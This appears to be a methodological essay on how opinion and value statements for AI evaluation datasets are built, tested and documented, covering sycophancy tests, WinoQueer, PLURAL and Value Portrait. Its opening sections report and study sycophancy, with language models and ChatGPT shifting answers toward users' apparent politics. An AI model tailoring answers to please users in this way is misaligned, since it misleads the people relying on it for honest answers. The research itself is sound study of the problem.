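*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Perez and colleagues tested for it in their model-written evaluations. They had a language model write short biographies of people with particular politics. The model being tested read a biography as the user's introduction and then answered a political question. If its answer changed with the user's politics, they counted this as sycophancy. According to Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' summary, models repeatedly agreed with the user's preferred answer, and training on human preferences could make this worse.

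A biography that exaggerates a group's views could make sycophancy seem more common in a test than it is in ordinary use. Suppose a model-written conservative says, "I'm a proud conservative who hates big government", then asks whether government should be smaller. This user has almost told the model which answer they want. A real conservative might mention a job, a town and two children, and ask the same question. A model may change its answer to agree with the first user but not the second.

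The biographies also need to reveal as much about liberals' views as about conservatives'. If the conservative ones contain strong opinions and the liberal ones mostly describe hobbies, a model that defers equally to everyone will seem to defer more to conservatives. A test can also score answers wrongly if it assumes that everyone in a group prefers the same one. Republicans are divided on abortion, for example, so a model that opposes it to please a Republican would often be wrong about what the user wants to hear.

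Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used simpler biographies that combined stated ideology, race, gender, age and education. The six open-weight models they tested this way gave liberal and conservative users answers that differed by 0.83 to 1.48 points on the five-point scale. The difference was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Race, gender, age and education had little effect.

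A plain statement of ideology is enough to change the answers, so caricatured biographies aren't the only cause of sycophancy. This result doesn't show what a longer, stereotyped biography would add. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues cite research which found that users' identities can sway a model to a different degree than their stated opinions do. A biography containing both would mix the two effects.

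Caricature could also reduce the measured effect if a model refuses to answer an extreme user. Even with the simple biographies, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts, and it more often failed to answer conservative users. The researchers excluded the model from the analysis. If they had averaged its remaining answers instead, they might have compared the two sides on different questions.

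#### What happens with real users

The best available check is an experiment described in the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Just before the November midterm elections, 160 American ChatGPT users each asked the same election questions from their own accounts, both with and without ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Two language models then rated the answers' slant with no indication of which were personalised.

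With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations on average. A related measure of how much memory changed the slant, in either direction, was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT told people how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These results are preliminary.

The effect seems much smaller than in the biography experiment, as expected if explicit biographies reveal more than real users do. But the comparison can't establish that, because the two experiments used different models, scales and questions, and many of the election questions called for information rather than an opinion. ChatGPT may also have had little information about some participants' politics.

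Researchers could measure the effect of caricature itself by recruiting real partisans and describing each one to the same model in three ways: by ideology alone, in the person's own words, and in a biography that a language model wrote from the ideological label. The model would answer the same questions after each description. If the biographies changed its answers more than the self-descriptions did, the difference would be the error that the biographies add to the test.

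## Repairing the statements and reporting how they were made

When people who hold a view reject too many of the dataset's statements of it, the builder can delete the worst ones. But deleting statements doesn't add missing reasons, and it may leave one side with fewer statements than the other. Small changes to a prompt, such as using names instead of group labels, help with only some groups. Four larger repairs change who supplies the content or who checks it.

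| Remedy | What it can fix | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders write the statements | Wrong reasons, wrong tone and missing views | Recruiting holders, and sometimes distress for them | The writers are untypical, or later processing changes what they wrote |
| Holders revise drafts | Wording that holders would reject | A careful reader for every draft | Revisers improve the reason in the draft and never add their own |
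| A model writes from survey answers | Positions that nobody holds | Little, once a good survey exists | The model invents the reasons |
| The builder keeps only statements whose supporters score high on the labelled value | Labels that don't match the people who agree | Dozens of raters per statement | The rule drops shared values and lets some flukes through |

### Statements from the community

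For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Chang and colleagues (2023) asked 295 LGBTQ+ adults which stereotypes and biases had harmed them. The researchers drew 182 different claims from the answers and put them into template sentences such as "LGBTQ people are sinful." They paired each sentence with one that makes the same claim about straight or cisgender (not transgender) people, which produced 45,540 pairs. A model's bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the sentence about LGBTQ+ people. An unbiased model would score 50, and the 20 models they tested averaged 66.5.

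The respondents were good authorities on which stereotypes had hurt them, which is what this benchmark needs. But they were the targets of these views, not the people who hold them, so their sentences don't show what religious conservatives believe. Someone who considers gay sex a sin might still reject "LGBTQ people are sinful", perhaps because they think everyone is a sinner. Dataset builders therefore have to decide what the statements are for before choosing a community to write them.

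The writers may also be unrepresentative of their community. Felkner and colleagues recruited through university mailing lists, online groups and social media. Their respondents were mostly American, with too many young people and too few Black, Hispanic and Native American people. Quotas like those for raters can correct some of this imbalance.

The same paper has some evidence that the source of a text matters. Felkner and colleagues gave 16 models further training on about 4.1 million sentences, either from news articles about LGBTQ+ issues or from tweets. The average bias score fell from 66.5 to 57.2 with the news and to 49.5 with the tweets. They attribute the difference to the tweets coming from the community. That is plausible, but they found the tweets by searching for bill numbers and for hashtags such as #transrightsarehumanrights, so allies probably wrote some of them. Tweets also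 differ from news articles in style and in how openly they take sides.

#### When a model processes the answers

Turning survey answers into short statements is slow and can be distressing. The people who did it for these benchmarks spent hours reading about violence against their own communities. Felkner, Thompson and May (2024), in *GPT is Not an Annotator*, tested whether GPT-3.5 Turbo could do this work. They gave it the LGBTQ+ answers and a new set of answers from 203 Jewish respondents, and asked it to extract each stereotype the respondents had described. For each answer, they prompted the model once for each stereotype a person had found, which made the task easier than it would be in practice.

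For the LGBTQ+ answers, 38% of the extracted claims were correct and another 22% needed only grammatical changes. But 31% were not in the respondent's answer, and 6% reversed its meaning. Reversals were most common for lesbians, at 29%. Many lesbian respondents described being catcalled, which the model turned into "Lesbians catcall others." The claims extracted from the Jewish answers were better, but nearly a fifth were still invented.

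These errors changed the benchmark's results. The researchers scored the same models on the human-extracted and GPT-extracted versions and calculated *R*², the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other can predict. *R*² was 0.73 for the Jewish benchmark and only 0.14 for the LGBTQ+ one. Both versions used the same survey answers and templates, so the extraction step caused the difference between their scores.

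A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes than GPT-3.5, an older model, but they can be hard to notice. When GPT-3.5 couldn't find a claim in a respondent's answer, it often supplied a familiar stereotype, such as that Jewish people "are greedy". Because some people do hold this stereotype, a checker would have to compare it with the respondent's answer to notice that the model had made it up. Holders therefore need to judge the final wording, even when the dataset starts from their own words.

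### Asking holders to revise drafts

Revising a draft should take holders less time than writing from scratch. In the GPT-3.5 results, about 60% of the claims were usable after at most a grammatical correction, and the other 40% needed rewriting or deleting. These proportions are a rough guide to the work involved, and they could be very different for a newer model or when the task is to draft opinions instead of extracting stereotypes.

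The main risk is that holders will keep the draft's subject even if their own reason is different. For example, a supporter of the death penalty who is given a sentence about the cost of prisons may write a better sentence about cost, when their own reason is that murderers deserve to die. If this happens with every draft, holders will have approved each statement, but the set will still consist of weak men.

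To reduce this risk, a builder can ask revisers for their own reasons before showing them any drafts, and then let them edit, replace or delete the drafts. If a draft came from a holder's survey answer, the reviser should see that answer too. Other holders should then rate the results, because revisers may be too generous to sentences they have just worked on.

### Writing from survey answers

*PLURAL* (July 2026) shows how a dataset builder can start from surveys of real people and still let a model write the text. The survey behind it covers 156,658 people in 92 countries. The dataset released so far uses 100 people from each of 20 countries, chosen to match their country's mix of sex, age and education.

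The researchers sorted the survey's questions into 59 groups and kept the 41 that ask how people should behave or which goals are worth pursuing. For each person and each group of questions, a language model received the person's demographic details and answers. It then invented five situations in which that person might ask an AI system for advice, each with one reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they would not. A second prompt expanded each reply. The paper reports about 500,000 examples, although 2,000 people, 41 groups and five situations multiply to 410,000.

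This method should prevent many hollow men, because a real person gave the survey answer behind each preferred reply. It can also preserve differences between people. In a test with five countries, a classifier identified a person's country from their survey answers 89% of the time and from the generated text 78% of the time. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Rare views can still disappear, since a random sample of 100 people from a country has about a 13% chance of missing a view that 2% of its people hold.

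#### Reasons the survey never recorded

The survey's fixed options record positions but not reasons, so the model has to supply the reasons. The first prompt asks for a "strong value-grounded argument" and warns the model not to seem neutral, and the second asks for a convincing answer. In one example, a worker asks whether to join an unofficial strike over dangerous conditions. The preferred reply advises against it because employers may fire strikers and official complaints are safer. A respondent who would never join such a strike might have different reasons, such as loyalty to an employer or a dislike of conflict.

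The prompts may also make mild opinions sound strong. If a respondent only slightly preferred one survey option, the model will still write a confident argument for it. The rejected replies have a further problem. The model writes them to contrast with the respondent's answer, so they are an outsider's version of the opposing view and aren't based on any respondent's answer.

The researchers read 50 randomly chosen examples and judged that 98% were faithful to the survey questions and answers. With a sample this small, the true figure could be from about 90% to nearly 100%. They also found some cultural mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. This check could show whether a reply took the respondent's side, but not whether it gave the respondent's reasons.

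#### What the 176 evaluators judged

The researchers also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare answers from a model trained on one country's data with answers from another model. These evaluators chose the answer "more typical of values commonly held" in their country, but didn't judge the dataset's text.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
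| The original model | 72% | 58% | 71% | 66% |
| A model trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | Not tested | 57% |

The figures are estimated probabilities that an evaluator would choose the model trained on *PLURAL*. Neither result for Brazil clearly differs from 50%. The researchers used the 36 questions on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the preferences would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

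These results are good evidence that the survey data moved the model in a recognisable direction for India and Japan. They are weaker evidence of faithful representation, because asking what is typical of a country invites stereotypes. Most evaluators in India and Brazil were men, and most were under 30. The evaluators also said which answer was closer to their own values, but the paper doesn't analyse those replies, because the sample was too small to estimate a whole population's values.

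A dataset builder could keep the survey's strengths and avoid most invented reasons by adding one open question, "Why did you choose that answer?", and having the model use only the reasons people give.

### Keeping statements that track measured values

In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) use raters' own values to determine which values a text measures. They collected 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, Reddit or the advice column Dear Abby, and GPT-4o wrote five different answers to each. In total, 681 people rated how similar the answers were to their own thoughts, with about 46 rating each answer. The raters also completed a standard questionnaire that measures ten values, including tradition, security, power and benevolence (care for the people close to you).

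The researchers then correlated the ratings of each answer with the raters' scores on each value. They counted an answer as related to a value if the correlation was stronger than 0.3 in either direction and statistically significant. Of the 5,200 combinations of answer and value, 549 met this standard.

This method showed that text written to fit a label often doesn't match it. The researchers had first asked GPT-4o for answers that each expressed a particular value, and only 11.25% of them matched the intended value. They also tested 20 texts from each of two older datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, with 40 raters per text. The label matched the raters' measured values for one ValueNet text and two FULCRA texts. ValueNet had labelled "I bought her gifts from Amazon Prime" with universalism, or concern for all people and for nature, but people who scored high on universalism were less likely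 to say they would do or say it.

#### Too few raters

These tests were probably too small to give every label a fair chance. For a true correlation *r* and *n* raters, the chance of a significant result is roughly

Φ(arctanh(*r*) × √(*n* − 3) − 1.96)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. With *r* = 0.3 and *n* = 46, the chance is about 53%, well below the 80% that Han and colleagues intended. Reaching 80% would take about 85 raters. With 40 raters, the chance is about 47%, so roughly half of the labels with a true correlation of 0.3 would seem wrong. But even if the number of matches in the older datasets doubled, most of their labels would still have no support.

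Some unrelated texts will also pass by luck. With 46 raters, about 4% of combinations with no real relationship would reach a correlation of 0.3 in either direction. That would be about 220 of the 5,200 if none were related, so a substantial minority of the 549 that passed may have done so by chance. This might explain the result for an answer saying that love combines "emotional connection, shared experiences, and intentional dedication", which people who value power tended to rate higher and people who value benevolence lower. A builder who uses this method should confirm the surviving statements with new raters.

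#### Agreement that differs is not acceptance

Even with enough raters, the rule doesn't test whether holders accept a statement. If people who value tradition rate it 2 out of 6 and everyone else rates it 1, the correlation will be high even though neither group identifies much with the statement. If both groups rate another statement 5, the correlation will be close to zero and the rule will drop it. The rule therefore favours distinctive statements, as the sorting check on TwinViews did, and could remove statements that appeal to values both sides share.

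The method works best as a check on labels. If a dataset labels a statement "tradition", people who value tradition should usually be more willing to agree with it than people who don't. An endorsement test with a baseline can then show whether people who hold the value accept the wording.

### Over-correction

A dataset builder who has found straw men may make the opposite mistake and improve a view until its holders would no longer express it that way. Prompts that ask for convincing arguments encourage this, and so do editors who remove everything harsh or poorly argued. The result, an iron man, can be hard to notice because it looks like a generous account of the view.

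An iron man can also misrepresent the other side. *Don't Feed The Trolls* describes an interview in which the journalist Leslie Stahl asked the Republican politician Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with Ronald Reagan's record of raising taxes. Cantor falsely denied that Reagan had ever raised them. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates fell overall under Reagan. This claim was easier to defend, but Cantor hadn't made it, and it made Stahl's accurate objection seem ill-informed.

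The same thing can happen between the two columns of a dataset. Suppose the statement for the death penalty is that a state may execute people only when their guilt is beyond all doubt, and the opposing statement is that courts sometimes execute innocent people. Many supporters accept some risk of error, so the objection directly addresses their view. But when it is paired with this supporting statement, the opponent seems to have missed the point.

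Improving a view has legitimate uses. Aikin and Casey point out that people who want the truth should test their beliefs against the strongest opposition, and should construct it if nobody has put it forward. A dataset can include such statements if it labels them "strongest case" and doesn't attribute them to typical holders. When statements are meant to represent typical opinion, an endorsement test can miss an iron man, so a builder can also ask holders, "Is this a reason you would have given before you read it?"

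#### The Rapoport–Dennett rule

Under Daniel Dennett's rule, which draws on similar principles by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, critics should restate an opponent's position so clearly, vividly and fairly that the opponent finds no fault with the restatement, and only then criticise it. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, notes that people sometimes confuse this rule with "steel-manning", or making an argument stronger. The rule requires only a fair and clear restatement.

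An edit changes a claim when it changes what the holder would have to defend. Changing "Murderers have it coming" to "Murderers deserve to die" makes the wording clearer and leaves the claim much the same. Adding "if guilt is beyond all doubt" attaches a condition the holder may not accept. Editors can improve a statement's wording freely, but should ask holders before adding or removing a claim.

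Younis tested how restatements affect an audience. Participants read six short dialogues about which of two charities deserved a donation. One speaker argued for a charity. Before arguing for the other charity, the second speaker restated that argument accurately, misrepresented it or didn't restate it. In two experiments, with 200 participants each, participants rated how trustworthy the second speaker seemed and how reasonable the reply was on seven-point scales.

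| Comparison | Trustworthiness | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate restatement compared with misrepresentation | +0.39 | +0.74 |
| No restatement compared with misrepresentation | +0.35 | +0.67 |

Misrepresenting an opponent's view clearly made the speaker look worse, but restating it accurately had no significant advantage over not restating it at all. The experiments are therefore better evidence for avoiding distortion than for Dennett's claim that restating an opponent's view helps a critic persuade.

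They also tested only the audience's reaction. In a preliminary check, 81 other readers rated the accurate restatements 4.88 out of 7 for accuracy on average, and the distorted ones 2.54. The first speaker was fictional, so nobody could ask whether that speaker accepted the restatement. The speaker's acceptance is the part of the rule that matters most for a dataset. In an endorsement test, many people who hold the view judge the restatement, instead of one opponent.

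### When outsiders can reasonably write the statements

Some experiments need pairs of statements that match in length and topic, and people writing freely won't produce them. *WinoQueer* changed only the words for the group, so a difference in a model's response couldn't come from sentence length or structure. Some of the resulting sentences are claims that hardly anyone makes, such as that nobody likes cisgender people because they "are faking their identity". This is acceptable because the benchmark uses them as a comparison and doesn't present them as anyone's opinion. A builder can also take the claims from people who hold the views and have a researcher fit them into a common format.

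When a view is very rare, it can be too expensive to have its holders write the statements. If 2% of the population hold a view, a builder would have to screen about 5,000 people to find 100 holders. It may be better to have an outsider write the statements from books, speeches or websites by people who hold the view, and then have a few holders, even just ten, check them for serious errors. Ten people are too few to estimate a pass rate, but they might notice that the main reason for the view is missing.

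Writing or checking some material can harm the people who do it. Felkner and colleagues compare their annotators' work with content moderation, which has left some moderators with post-traumatic stress disorder. They still conclude that people who have experienced a prejudice are essential to building benchmarks for it. A builder can address both concerns by having outsiders or a model prepare the material, then paying willing community members to check a limited sample. People may also face punishment in their own country for expressing a view, and a builder may not want holders of a violent ideology to write new propaganda.

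Outsider-written statements are also reasonable in early pilots. A researcher testing whether raters understand the instructions doesn't need perfect examples. But pilot statements may stay in the published dataset because they already exist, so the builder should remove them or mark them as untested.

### A sample dataset record

A short record published with the dataset would save later users from reconstructing how its statements were made. The example below describes an invented dataset of 200 statements about the death penalty, 100 for it and 100 against.

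| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Author | A language model (name, version and date) drafted all 200 statements from holders' open-ended answers. Thirty supporters and 30 opponents revised the drafts for their own side. Researchers made no changes after the test. |
| Target of representation | Each statement gives one reason that some holders have. The set does not identify the typical view or the strongest case. |
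| Holder definition | US adults who said they favour or oppose the death penalty for murder, including people with firm and mild opinions in roughly their real proportions. |
| Baseline | For each side, 100 statements by other holders, of the same length and on the same question. |
| Test | On each side, 100 further holders each rated 20 statements without knowing the source. Every statement received ten ratings. A rating of "agree" or "strongly agree" counted as a pass. |
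| Pass rate, supporters | Dataset 74% (95% interval 69% to 79%); baseline 81%. Shortfall 7 points (1 to 13). Does not meet the 10-point limit set in advance. |
| Pass rate, opponents | Dataset 80% (76% to 84%); baseline 82%. Shortfall 2 points (−4 to 8). Meets the limit. |
| Coverage | The list of reasons comes from a separate sample of 60 holders on each side. Supporters: 9 of 12 reasons (0.75); baseline 11 of 12 (0.92). Opponents: 10 of 11 (0.91); baseline the same. |
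| Known gaps | Supporters' statements omit religious duty, relief for victims' families and plea bargaining. Eighteen of the 100 are about cost, the main reason for only 3 of 60 supporters. All participants came from one recruitment website, wrote in English and were mostly under 60. |

The intervals account for correlation between ratings of the same statement, using the same value of 0.2 as the earlier sample-size table. Each side gave the dataset's statements 1,000 ratings, which are equivalent to about 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or 357, independent ratings. The interval for the supporters' 74% is therefore 0.74 ± 1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 357).

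The record shows that the two sides' statements haven't reached the same standard, which matters to anyone who plans to compare a model's reactions to them. It doesn't prove that the supporters' statements are worse, because the difference between the two shortfalls is 5 points, with an interval from −3 to 13 that includes zero. A researcher could use the opponents' statements now and wait for better ones from supporters before making the comparison.

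To fill the known gaps, the builder could replace most of the 18 statements about cost with statements about the three missing reasons, written by supporters who hold them, and then test the new statements in the same way. The pass rates in the record apply only to the wording that holders rated, so anyone who edits, translates or selects from the statements should start a new record. That record should list the pass rate as "not tested" until someone tests the new version.
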